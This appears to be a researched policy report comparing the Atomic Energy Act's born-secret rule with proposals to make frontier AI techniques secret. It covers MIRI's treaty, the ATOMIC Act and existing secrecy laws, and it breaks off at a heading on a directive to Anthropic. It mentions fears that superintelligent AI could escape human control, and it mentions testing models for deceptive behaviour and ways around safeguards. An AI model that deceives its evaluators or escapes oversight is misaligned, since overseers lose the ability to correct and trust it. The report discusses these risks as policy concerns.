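# Proposals to Make Frontier AI Techniques Secret from Creation, on the Model of the Atomic Energy Act

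## How the Atomic Energy Act makes information secret from creation

Information is "born secret" when the law classifies it from the moment it is created, without an official having to decide that it is secret. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, like the 1946 statute it replaced, applies this rule to nuclear weapons and nuclear energy, the only subject the United States treats this way. The rule covers private citizens as well as government laboratories, so a person who has never held a security clearance or taken federal money can produce a nuclear secret by working something out on their own.

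Some writers now propose or predict the same rule for AI techniques, the methods and know-how companies use to build and improve the most capable AI systems. Anyone drafting or judging such a law needs to understand how the nuclear law works, which differs in several ways from the popular idea of it.

### An official's decision or a definition

Most American government secrets are national security information. A president's executive order describes what officials may classify, but a piece of information stays unclassified until an official with the right authority examines it and determines that it fits. Nuclear information in the category that Congress named Restricted Data needs no such determination. Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information*, a history and manual of the American system, that information belongs to this category from its origination if it fits the definition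 in the Atomic Energy Act. He calls such information "born classified."

Officials weigh the harm of disclosing national security information when they classify it and again when they declassify it. With Restricted Data, they weigh that harm, in theory, only at declassification. If officials do nothing, nuclear information stays secret, unlike ordinary information, which stays public. As Quist describes it, the nuclear rule rests on the assumption that a new discovery might matter so much to national security that it needs control before any official has had time to review it.

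The other difference is that information can be Restricted Data even if the government neither owns nor controls it. When people produce such information without government funds or access to secrets, it is usually called privately generated Restricted Data. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that follows government secrecy, calls the power to classify such work "constitutionally questionable" and dates its most recent use to 2001, when the Energy Department applied it to a laser process for enriching uranium.

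In practice, the rule is less automatic than the phrase "secret from creation" suggests, because somebody still has to read a document and decide whether it fits the definition, as Quist concedes in a note. Under Energy Department regulations of 1998, privately generated information becomes Restricted Data only when the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy makes the determination personally and in writing, and neither may delegate the task. The department thus made secrecy for private work depend on a senior official's decision, which Congress had designed the system to do without. The Act's wording still makes a private discovery Restricted Data from the start, so a researcher who publishes before one of them signs has reason to wonder whether the Act or the regulation governs.

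Research on new methods of isotope separation, which can yield bomb material, is an exception to secrecy from creation. Under rules that the Atomic Energy Commission issued in 1967 and 1972, as Quist describes them, such research may proceed in the open until it shows "reasonable potential for the separation of practical quantities of special nuclear material".

### The 1946 Act and the complaint about publishing

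Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* a year after Hiroshima. It moved nuclear work from the Army to a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission and continued much of the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. Quist notes that the project had already treated all its atomic information as born classified. This was easy to do because the information originated inside a secret government project, and for years afterwards most American nuclear research took place in the Commission's own facilities. By contrast, private firms developed much of conventional weapons technology and then offered it to the government, which had to act to make it secret. Frontier AI is more like conventional weapons technology in this respect, because companies develop it for sale.

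The first draft of the bill, which Senator Brien McMahon introduced in December 1945, was milder. It would have left "basic scientific information" free while restricting "related technical information". The drafters could not maintain this distinction. One witness, W. H. Davis, told the Senate committee that basic knowledge and practical know-how "run into one another in indescribable confusion". Members of Congress were already worried that the Espionage Act of 1917 was too weak to protect nuclear secrets when, in early 1946, news broke of Soviet atomic spying in Canada. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, in Physics Today, traces the news to a leak by General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, and suggests that Restricted Data might never have existed without it.

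Congress responded by defining Restricted Data very broadly in the 1946 Act, as "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. Data was excluded only if the Commission found that it could be published "without adversely affecting the common defense and security".

Researchers in the 1940s complained that they could not tell what they were allowed to publish. The Act defined Restricted Data by subject, and the subjects covered a good part of nuclear physics, so what a scientist could safely publish depended on which parts the Commission had released so far. According to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*, physicists at the University of Pennsylvania studied the bomb without access to secrets, in seminars where no speaker was an expert on his topic. They worked from the fission papers of the 1930s and from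 the Smyth report, a technical history that the government issued three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Under the 1946 definition, a new conclusion about weapons drawn from these public sources would have been Restricted Data until the Commission decided otherwise.

Congress had written openness into the Act as a purpose alongside security, and it kept both in 1954. Section 141 (42 U.S.C. § 2161) directs the Commission to control Restricted Data so "as to assure the common defense and security". Under the same section, the Commission should also permit and encourage the spread of scientific and technical information, to provide the "free interchange of ideas and criticism" on which progress depends. But this principle applies only so far as it is consistent with the security policy, and in section 1 of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* Congress called defence and security the "paramount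 objective".

### What Congress changed in 1954

By 1954 electricity companies wanted reactors, and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian nuclear technology with friendly countries. Congress rewrote the Act without giving up the born-secret rule. The definition of Restricted Data, now section 11y, covers all data concerning any of these:

1. "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons";
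2. production of what the Act calls "special nuclear material", namely plutonium, enriched uranium and whatever else the Commission adds to the list;
3. "the use of special nuclear material in the production of energy".

It excludes data that the Commission has declassified or removed from the category under section 142.

The word "design" was new. Congress defined it to include plans and blueprints, the information in them, and "the research and development data pertinent to the information contained therein". Research and development includes "theoretical analysis", so the definition covers a calculation on paper as well as a blueprint. The word "data" is equally broad. *Restricted Data*, the Department of Energy's short definition of that term, uses "all information" instead.

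No part of the definition depends on who produced the data, whether releasing it would do harm, or whether it has already been published. The third part covers the operation of civilian power stations, so the category has always included ordinary commercial engineering as well as bombs.

Industry gained access to Restricted Data less directly than many summaries suggest. The 1954 Act did not expressly let companies see it for commercial purposes. The Commission instead used its administrative powers to set up an Access Permit Program on April 20, 1955, which let firms use data on civil applications in their own business. It also created a lesser clearance, the "L", for staff who needed only the less sensitive material. The Department of Energy's *10 CFR 725.6* (1976) excludes from these permits Top Secret information and anything on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons. Most of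 the information stayed secret from the public in the meantime, which makes the programme a precedent for sharing secrets among vetted companies.

The test for declassification changed too, so that data could now leave the category if publishing it posed no "undue risk" to the common defence and security. The 1946 test had been severe because it ruled out any adverse effect, and almost any nuclear fact might have one. The new wording lets officials accept some risk for the sake of a benefit. Congress also added "industrial progress" and "public understanding" to the reasons for spreading information, and Quist says those additions provided the basis for much of the declassification that followed.

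### How data leaves the category

Section 142 requires the Commission to determine "from time to time" which Restricted Data it can publish without undue risk, and then to declassify that data. It also requires a "continuous review" of the whole category. The statute still refers to the Commission, but Congress split it up in 1974. Its powers over secrecy passed first to the Energy Research and Development Administration and then, in 1977, to the Department of Energy.

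Some information leaves the Restricted Data category without becoming public. If the Department of Energy and the Department of Defense agree that information relates primarily to the military use of nuclear weapons, and that the armed forces can protect it as ordinary defence information, it moves to a category called Formerly Restricted Data. Despite its name, this information remains classified, but military personnel can see it with their normal clearances. The Department of Energy and the Director of National Intelligence can similarly agree to move information about other countries' nuclear programmes into the category of national security information.

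The tests for releasing Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data to the public are worded slightly differently. The Federation of American Scientists, in *A summary of declassification policies for the different categories of classified information*, lists "undue risk" for Restricted Data and "unreasonable risk" for Formerly Restricted Data. If the Departments of Energy and Defense disagree about releasing data on the military use of weapons, the president decides.

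For decades the government read the Act to mean that declassification was permanent. Officials came to regret some of what they had released between 1955 and 1978 while promoting nuclear power, and India's 1974 nuclear explosion increased concern about proliferation. Congress responded in 1981 with section 148, which lets the Energy Department restrict certain unclassified nuclear information, including some it had already declassified. The U.S. Code now also allows weapon-design information to return from Formerly Restricted Data to Restricted Data if the Energy and Defense Departments agree that this serves national security.

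### Offences and injunctions

The U.S. Code enforces the secrecy of Restricted Data through two main criminal offences, communicating it and acquiring it, and a further section aimed mostly at insiders. These provisions differ mainly in scienter, the knowledge or intent a person must have to be guilty.

| Offence | Who can commit it | Scienter | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicating, section 2274(a) | Anyone who has the data, lawfully or not | Intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Life imprisonment; the court may instead impose a term of years, a fine of up to $100,000, or both |
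| Communicating, section 2274(b) | Anyone who has the data, lawfully or not | "Reason to believe" that someone will use the data for either of those ends | Ten years, $50,000, or both |
| Acquiring, section 2275 | Anyone | The same intent as in section 2274(a) | The same as in section 2274(a) |
| Disclosing, section 2277 | Past and present federal employees, members of the armed forces, contractors, licensees and their staff; also anyone who conspires to communicate or receive the data | Knowing, or having reason to believe, that the data is Restricted Data and that the recipient lacks authority to receive it | A fine of $12,500 |

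The Act does not make it a crime to create Restricted Data. A physicist may lawfully derive it and then, as Quist observes, find that she lacks the clearance to possess her own result. The criminal sections are narrower than Quist's statement that the Act prohibits passing such data to anyone without authority to receive it. An outsider who acts alone commits neither of the communication offences if she means no harm and has no reason to expect it. The phrase "reason to believe" is therefore important, because it does not require proof of any purpose. A prosecutor could argue that anybody who publishes weapons information has reason to believe that a hostile government will read and use it.

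The 1946 Act allowed a death sentence if the jury recommended it and the offender had meant to injure the United States. Congress abolished that penalty in 1969.

Because prosecution comes only after a secret is out, the Act also allows the government to seek an injunction beforehand. Under *42 USC 2280*, the Attorney General may ask a court for one when the Commission judges that a person "has engaged or is about to engage" in a violation of the Act. The court may grant the order once the Commission has made that showing. In 1946 the Commission could apply to the court itself, but the later text gives that role to the Attorney General. An injunction still requires an actual or impending violation, so the questions about scienter apply here too. According to Quist, the government has sued a defiant private party over Restricted Data only once, in 1979, when it tried to stop The Progressive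 magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb.

### A student's bomb design

John Aristotle Phillips, a physics student at Princeton without a security clearance, wrote a paper in 1976 on how a terrorist group might design a crude atomic bomb. He wanted to show that the design was no longer much of a secret and that governments should guard nuclear material instead. He used declassified books and reports and his own calculations, and he telephoned contractors and chemical companies under false pretences. His adviser, the physicist Freeman Dyson, had agreed to supervise him on the condition that Dyson would not give him any classified information.

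The paper contained data concerning the design of an atomic weapon, which the definition of Restricted Data covers, and a student's theoretical analysis falls within the term "research and development". The declassified facts he began with were not Restricted Data, because the Commission had removed them from that category. But no official had declassified his conclusions, and the definition has no exception for results that a person derives from public sources. On the plain wording, some of the paper was probably Restricted Data as soon as he wrote it down, although a defence lawyer could reply that he had only rearranged what the government had already released.

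Phillips committed no crime by writing the paper. On these facts, handing it in for a grade was not a crime either, because he did not intend to harm the United States and had little reason to think that Dyson would. Section 2277 did not cover Phillips, because he was not an insider. If a contractor's employee had knowingly given him Restricted Data over the telephone, the employee could have been fined up to $2,500, the maximum at the time.

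Phillips's legal position changed in February 1977. Newspapers had made him famous, and someone from the Pakistani embassy tried to buy the design. Phillips went to the FBI. If he had sold the design, he would have had at least reason to believe that the data would benefit a foreign nation, and he could have faced up to ten years in prison, or up to life if a jury found that he intended the benefit. The buyer would also have committed an offence by trying to acquire Restricted Data for Pakistan's advantage. The Attorney General could have sought an injunction to prevent the sale.

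Accounts differ on what the government did about the paper. Time reported that it "had to be classified by the Federal Government", and that public sources became a top-secret document once Phillips had put them together. It is better supported that no agency seized the paper, and that Dyson gave it an A and took it out of circulation himself. Phillips is not on Quist's list of disputes over privately generated Restricted Data, and Quist states that the government went to court only in 1979, which rules out an injunction. Time also reported that Pakistani agents tried to kidnap Phillips, while other versions mention only the attempt to buy the paper, so Time's story may have grown over the years. An official may still have privately concluded that the paper contained Restricted Data, but under the 1954 Act this would not have changed its status, because any Restricted Data in it had been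 secret since Phillips wrote it.

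## Who proposes the same for AI, and for what purpose

No bill in Congress would make AI techniques born secret. The fullest version of a comparable rule is a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task. The treaty would go further than secrecy and forbid some of the research. Most other statements relevant to a born-secret rule for AI are predictions that the government will take over the laboratories, legal analyses of what it could do, or warnings from opponents.

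### The nearest bill and the legal analyses

The ATOMIC Act, sponsored in 2026 by Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, would have scientists at the Energy Department's national laboratories test the largest AI models for nuclear risks, including whether a model can generate Restricted Data (Deseret News, 2026). The bill would apply to developers that have invested $2 billion in AI over five years or have used a very large amount of computing power to train their models. Its reported terms would not stop a company from publishing how it trained a model.

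*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) also borrows from the nuclear field, but from its safety rules. Under this plan, federal agencies would publish a scale of AI hazard levels modelled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear hazards, and independent examiners would work inside AI companies.

Legal scholars have written more directly about the subject but have not proposed a law. In *AI "Born Secret"?*, Zhang and Henderson ask whether the existing Atomic Energy Act covers an AI model that can explain how to build a nuclear bomb. They think it may, and that openly released model weights might themselves be born secret if the public could extract weapons information from them. That would make the nuclear information inside a model secret, but not the method used to train it. Mark and Scher (2025) consider classifying AI research itself, which they call a classic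 prior restraint.

The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the born-secret doctrine, export controls and the Invention Secrecy Act among the precedents to study for protecting "algorithmic secrets", but leaves open whether to adopt any of them. According to the agenda, companies increasingly leave algorithmic insights unpublished for commercial reasons, so a statute would partly require what they already do by choice.

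### Keeping a lead over China

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the manifesto *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) summarises his argument that superintelligence may well arrive before the end of the decade, and that alarming demonstrations or accidents on the way will make the national security agencies take notice. The president will then receive proposals that seem outrageous today, from locking down the laboratories to nationalising the research. In this summary, Aschenbrenner is predicting a lockdown rather than proposing one. He had also criticised OpenAI's security in an internal memo before the company dismissed him, allegedly for leaking, but better security inside a company is a much smaller demand than a law that binds researchers everywhere.

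In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally proposed "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI (quoted in Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). A government programme can keep its own work secret through contracts and ordinary classification. It would need a born-secret rule only to cover work by companies and universities outside it.

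Harris and Harris, of the consultancy Gladstone AI, spent a year investigating how such a project might work and interviewed more than 100 specialists. They conclude that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory, and that until the laboratories are secure "there is no lead for us to lose". They take seriously a scenario in which China watches an American company approach superintelligence, steals what it needs, and then sabotages the company's remaining work. Outsiders cannot easily check the claim about penetration, because much of the evidence comes from unnamed insiders and Harris and Harris blacked out parts of the text.

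In their executive summary, Harris and Harris call for secure data centres, safer supply chains, stronger security at the companies and a chain of command for superintelligent systems, but they do not ask Congress to classify AI techniques. They also leave open whether the government should nationalise the laboratories or hire them under contract.

Officials have used similar language about finished models. At a conference in Washington in June 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the capabilities of the most powerful models to nuclear weapons, according to *Нейросети приравняли к атомной бомбе* (Antipov, 2026), a report in the Russian technology press. He supported tight controls on who could use particular models, citing the risk that rivals would steal American work and use it against the United States.

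A supporter of born-secret law could still argue from these premises that guards and background checks make theft harder but do nothing about a company that publishes a technique, or a university group that discovers the same technique independently. A rule that attaches to the information itself would cover both. But Harris and Harris are mainly worried about spies, insiders and compromised equipment, and declaring a technique secret does not secure the computer that holds it.

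### Stopping dangerous AI from being built

The MIRI researchers instead fear that a superintelligent system would escape human control and cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building one until it can be done safely. The researchers concede that the political will for this does not yet exist. Most of the draft agreement concerns computer chips and large training runs, but Article VIII restricts research.

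The version on the website If Anyone Builds It, a companion to a 2025 book on the same danger, puts five kinds of work under the heading of restricted research:

1. better methods for creating frontier models, if they would improve the models' capabilities or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use;
2. methods for training AI across scattered computers or on consumer hardware;
3. research into kinds of AI other than machine learning;
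4. advances in manufacturing AI chips;
5. designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

An international body would then sort all of this research into two classes, controlled and banned. Controlled research could continue, but governments would monitor it and make it available for review. Governments would have to prevent banned research entirely, and no country could fund, teach or publish it. The article leaves it to a Research Controls division to decide which of the five kinds belong in which class. The division could also help to change the definitions later.

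The restrictions in the version by Scher and colleagues are narrower than those in the website version, which would restrict far more ordinary computer science. The Scher version has four categories, uses "prohibited" instead of "banned", and covers a new training method only if it would significantly advance AI towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the computing power required. Other kinds of AI are no longer a separate category, but the article still covers them where they would lead to superintelligence. The text expressly permits work on specific applications such as drug discovery and medical diagnosis.

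Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but defend it with an argument about computing power. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only about 10²² in a little over four years, so developers could train it without being monitored. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take roughly two years to perform 10²⁴ operations and a week to perform 10²².

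The threefold figure is a historical average, and progress may be slower or come in jumps. Scher and colleagues worry more about jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required computing by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of normal progress. Secrecy would not remove this danger, because a company that keeps a discovery secret can still use it to train a more capable model.

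Scher and colleagues cite the 1946 Atomic Energy Act as precedent for Article VIII and quote its definition of Restricted Data. The precedent supports the treaty's limits on publishing and sharing better than its ban on research, because people may lawfully create Restricted Data under the nuclear law, whereas the treaty would require every member country to punish people for doing restricted research.

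Scher and colleagues also note that, under the nuclear system, private individuals can create Restricted Data by accident, so an agency has to decide day to day what counts as restricted. Their treaty would therefore require each country to have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers working near that boundary and runs a secure system for reporting and containing accidental discoveries.

### Two purposes, two statutes

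A statute meant to preserve an American lead would let research continue in secret, while one meant to prevent superintelligence would have to stop the research. The purpose therefore affects most of the provisions a drafter would write.

| Provision | To keep a lead over China | To stop dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the research | Lawful for approved people and companies | Unlawful if banned |
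| Sharing among vetted American companies | Useful, as with the nuclear access permits of 1955 | Unlawful if the research is banned |
| Chinese inspectors | Excluded | Admitted |
| Main ground for ending the restriction | Rivals already have the technique, or its civilian value outweighs the risk | Researchers can reliably control superintelligent AI |

The two statutes conflict most over inspectors. Scher and colleagues want American and Chinese officials to interview each other's researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations, because neither country would stop on trust alone. A law that hid American techniques from China would obstruct those checks. They expect a ban in the United States alone to achieve little, because they estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

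A concern about safety does not always lead to a ban. Samuel Hammond proposed a government-led project in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), with three tiers of research modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories:

- **Green:** low-risk work that uses or extends existing models, which companies could continue undisturbed. Hammond put nearly all commercial products of the time here.
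- **Orange:** medium-risk work, such as building models slightly more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023. Companies would disclose their plans to the government in confidence, accept safety tests and outside audits, and keep their model weights private.
- **Red:** high-risk work, including the largest training runs, which companies could do only in secure data centres that the government owned.

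The duty to disclose would apply to every AI company under American jurisdiction, including those outside the project. Like the Atomic Energy Act, Hammond's scheme would base a company's duties on the kind of work it does. But his orange tier mainly requires companies to tell the government more. It does not forbid them to publish their techniques, so a drafter who wanted secrecy from creation would have to add that provision.

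### What Andreessen says officials told him

Venture capitalist Marc Andreessen says that officials in the Biden administration threatened to classify the mathematics behind AI. He made the claim to Bari Weiss in December 2024, in The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, and to Ross Douthat of the New York Times the following month. Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing* reprints a long extract from the Douthat interview.

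In that account, Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz met senior White House staff in May 2024. The officials told them that two or three large companies would control AI under direct government regulation. When the investors asked how anyone could ban open-source AI, since it was only mathematics and code on the internet, the officials allegedly replied, "We classified entire areas of physics during the Cold War," and said they would do the same for mathematics or AI if they needed to. In the earlier telling, the officials added that whole branches of physics had become secret and stopped progressing.

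Even if Andreessen's memory is accurate, he was describing a threat, and there was no bill or written plan behind it. He does not name the officials in the published extract. He also had a political interest in the story, since he had given at least $4.5 million to groups supporting Donald Trump and cited the administration's attitude to technology as a reason. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was 'very scared' after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) describes the meetings as important to his endorsement of Trump. The administration's public measures were much milder than what he says he heard.

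OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disputed part of the account when Weiss put it to him. TechCrunch reported that Altman had attended meetings with the administration and other companies and had heard no plan to restrict AI to a few firms. He did not address the remark about physics. When the clip resurfaced in March 2026, David Sacks, who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, commented "True" in a post that drew nearly 60 million views, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), an advocacy site. Sacks did not work for Biden, so his endorsement adds no independent evidence about the meeting.

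The historical claim is partly right. The 1946 Act covered a good part of nuclear physics, but fission research already in print stayed public. Physics also kept advancing in secret at the government's own laboratories, which went on to develop the hydrogen bomb.

Quist attributes the physicists' acceptance of these rules to the war, when so many leading academic scientists worked in the Manhattan Project that peacetime controls no longer seemed strange to them. AI researchers have had no comparable experience, so they might resist the same rules more strongly.

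### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

In February 2025 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons argues that such comparisons are misdirecting American policy. She points out that only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, whereas the head of an AI company can release a model to the public, and the harm comes later, when some users use it maliciously. Two other experts she quotes say that nothing in the nuclear field compares to the public release of a powerful, general-purpose tool. She does accept that both technologies put enormous responsibility in the hands of single individuals. Above all, she wants to gain time for the government to deal with the threats, which fits poorly with a programme dedicated to racing.

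Hammond had already defended the Manhattan Project comparison in 2023. He conceded that it was imperfect but used it to argue against a pause, since the wartime project had tried to master a dangerous technology instead of slowing it down. He wanted the government to fund models far beyond what companies could then afford and test them in sealed facilities, so that officials would learn of dangers years before such models became economical to build.

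A stronger reply is that lawmakers can borrow from nuclear law without believing that AI resembles a bomb. For example, *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025), an earlier essay by Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic in The National Interest, takes from the 1954 Act the idea of central federal rules under which private industry can grow, but not the idea of secrecy. Scher and colleagues likewise use the 1946 Act as a precedent for restricting information, and their argument depends little on whether AI resembles a bomb in other respects.

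This reply does not resolve Gibbons's concern about public release. A born-secret rule would cover the know-how behind a model, so a company could obey it and still sell a model that helped a customer attack a power grid. Testing models before release, as the ATOMIC Act would require for nuclear risks, deals with that kind of misuse more directly.

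## What existing law can already keep secret

Suppose a private laboratory with no government contract discovers how to train frontier models for a tenth of the usual cost. Its researchers hold no security clearances, have seen no classified information, and want to publish the method. Officials fear that Chinese companies would be using it within weeks. A born-secret statute could cover the paper from its first draft. No existing law clearly does, although several come close. In June 2026, however, the government controlled an AI company's products without relying on any secrecy law.

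### Ordinary classification

Officials could not classify the paper under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009 to govern national security information. The order lets an official classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if someone produced it within the government or on its behalf, and the laboratory's method meets none of those conditions. The order was still in force in the second half of 2026. The Information Security Oversight Office applied it in a notice of August 3 (ISOO 2026) and issued guidance on classification markings on September 28.

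If the laboratory sent its draft paper to the National Security Agency for comment, the agency could classify its own assessment, because government employees would have written it. The laboratory could still publish the paper. A government contract would let officials classify whatever the laboratory then produced for the government, but the laboratory made this discovery without a contract and could decline one.

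A president could delete the ownership condition, but this would achieve little without help from Congress. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, by the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026), points out that an executive order cannot create new penalties or licensing duties unless it enforces powers that a statute already grants. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that classifying private AI research would take new legislation. It relies partly on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect an agency to show clear authority from Congress before it decides matters of great economic or political importance. It allows that emergency powers might let the government restrict dangerous AI in a true emergency.

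### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 can apply even when a private person or company owns an invention outright and developed it without government support, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*. The patent office screens applications by subject and refers sensitive ones to the military and other agencies. If an agency head believes disclosure would be "detrimental to national security", the office issues a secrecy order, which blocks the patent and forbids the inventor to reveal the invention. The mildest orders ban only exports, while the strictest classify the application and prohibit all disclosure.

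An inventor has few ways to fight a secrecy order. *Your patent sucks* (Hansen, 2026), a video by a patent attorney, explains that each order lasts a year but the government can renew it indefinitely. Violating one can bring a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The inventor can petition the patent office and then appeal within the agency, but cannot ask a court to lift the order. She can seek compensation, but it is hard to prove what an invention would have earned had it reached the market. Two inventors who sued the Air Force over a secrecy order settled in 2015 for $63,000.

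The patent office's figures, collected in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, show how rarely the government uses this power on private inventors:

| Fiscal year | Orders in force at year's end | New orders | New "John Doe" orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 |

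"John Doe" secrecy orders apply to private inventors who are neither government employees nor contractors. Academic cryptographers received some in the 1970s. New orders of all kinds rose about eightfold between 2020 and 2024, mostly at the request of the Navy and the Air Force, but none of the 356 new orders in 2024 was a John Doe order. Hansen reports 18 John Doe orders for 2025, with 6,543 orders of all kinds in force. The Federation of American Scientists considers John Doe orders constitutionally suspect because they restrain a private citizen's speech in advance. As of 2007, nobody had successfully challenged them in court (Federation of American Scientists, 2007).

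The laboratory can avoid all this by not applying for a patent. If it posts its paper online instead, the patent office has nothing to screen. The Act therefore works best on inventors who want a patent, and it gives a company that fears a secrecy order a reason to publish first or keep its method a trade secret.

If the laboratory did apply for a patent, the government might issue a secrecy order, but outsiders cannot predict whether it would because the government has not released its current criteria. A cheaper training method has enormous commercial value, which is partly why a rival would want it. In 2012 the patent office asked for comments on withholding patent applications that could harm national economic security, a standard that would fit the laboratory's method more easily than a military standard would.

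### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president more power over companies, but its purpose is to secure supplies for national defence. It lets the government put its orders ahead of those from a company's other customers, allocate scarce materials and demand information about industry. De Mooy names it as the government's way to make AI companies hand over their models for testing if they refuse. The Biden administration relied on the Act in an October 2023 executive order that required developers to report their largest training runs. President Trump rescinded that order on his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

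Under the Act, the government could probably make the laboratory describe its method to officials. It might also require the laboratory to put a government project first, and officials could then classify the results. But neither step would stop the laboratory from publishing what it had already discovered. An aggressive government lawyer might argue that the power to allocate materials includes deciding who may receive technical information, but a court that applied the major questions doctrine would probably want much clearer words from Congress.

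### Nuclear secrets inside AI models

The Atomic Energy Act already restricts private speech about nuclear weapons, and Zhang and Henderson argue that it extends to the output of AI models. If a model's output contains instructions for building a nuclear bomb, the developer may be communicating Restricted Data, even if the model assembled the instructions from public sources. In the 1979 Progressive case, the government argued that the danger lay in combining concepts that nobody had disclosed together before, and language models routinely combine scattered information.

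A prosecutor would still have to prove what the developer knew or intended, at least that it had "reason to believe" someone would misuse the data. Zhang and Henderson suggest that developers' own warnings could prove this. Anthropic, for example, wrote in October 2024 that it believed models were substantially closer to posing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks than a year earlier. If so, a company that tests for nuclear risks and publishes the results would give prosecutors better evidence against itself than one that doesn't test.

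Zhang and Henderson see "a high chance" of liability even for a chatbot's answer drawn from public sources. This probably overstates the risk. They rely heavily on the Progressive case, in which one trial court issued only a preliminary injunction that does not bind other courts. The Energy Department's 1998 regulations also leave decisions about privately generated information to its two most senior officials, who could not personally review the answers of a chatbot with millions of users.

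Zhang and Henderson distinguish closed models from open ones. A company with a closed model keeps the model weights on its own computers and can filter the answers that users receive. If the filter works, they argue, the model itself might not be born secret, and the Act would apply only to any nuclear secrets in its outputs. A company that releases the weights loses this control, because open models are extremely difficult to filter. Zhang and Henderson therefore suggest that open weights might be born secret from the moment training puts nuclear information in them. They add that this might apply only to the weights that hold the information, but separating those weights would be hard because a model does not store each fact in a separate place.

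The Act's offences support this distinction more than its definition of Restricted Data does. A bomb design in a locked cabinet is still Restricted Data, and by the same logic so is one inside a closed model. Filters matter because the main offence is communicating the data, which a company with a working filter has not done. A company that releases the weights irrevocably gives the design to anyone who downloads them.

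None of this makes an AI technique secret. The Act's definition of Restricted Data covers only nuclear subjects, so it does not cover a method for training models more cheaply, even if somebody later uses that method to train a model that can design a bomb. The laboratory's paper would contain Restricted Data only if it included nuclear information, such as weapons questions and answers from the training data.

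Zhang and Henderson also warn that the Atomic Energy Act may override state laws. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for mass casualties from nuclear and other weapons that their models helped to create, but the governor vetoed it. If it had become law, a developer could have argued that the Act leaves the regulation of nuclear information entirely to the federal government. Congress could avoid the same dispute over AI techniques by stating in a new statute what the states may still regulate.

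The *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act, introduced in the U.S. Congress on July 27, would help officials find out which models produce nuclear secrets. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026), the Energy Department would run a testing programme for seven years and report to Congress within the first year on whether more legislation was needed. Testers would also look for deceptive behaviour and ways around a model's safeguards. Developers would have to give the department access and technical information, and the bill would protect their trade secrets. A legislative aide to Rep. Celeste Maloy told Deseret News that the bill was "not putting guardrails on" AI.

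### The executive order of June 2, 2026

In June 2026 the Trump administration restricted access to some of the most capable AI models without classifying them. The administration began with a voluntary scheme under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyber operations. The NSA director would use the benchmark to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

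Officials can classify the benchmark under the ordinary rules because the government produces it. If they do, a developer may not know in advance whether its model will qualify. De Mooy contrasts this with older export controls, for which the government published technical thresholds, such as encryption key length, and kept only its assessment methods secret. A born-secret statute for AI would need such a public boundary even more, because people could violate the statute by publishing.

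Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. The legal journal Just Security argues that courts would have quickly blocked a compulsory scheme, because the order relied on no statute that would permit one.

### The directive to Anthropic

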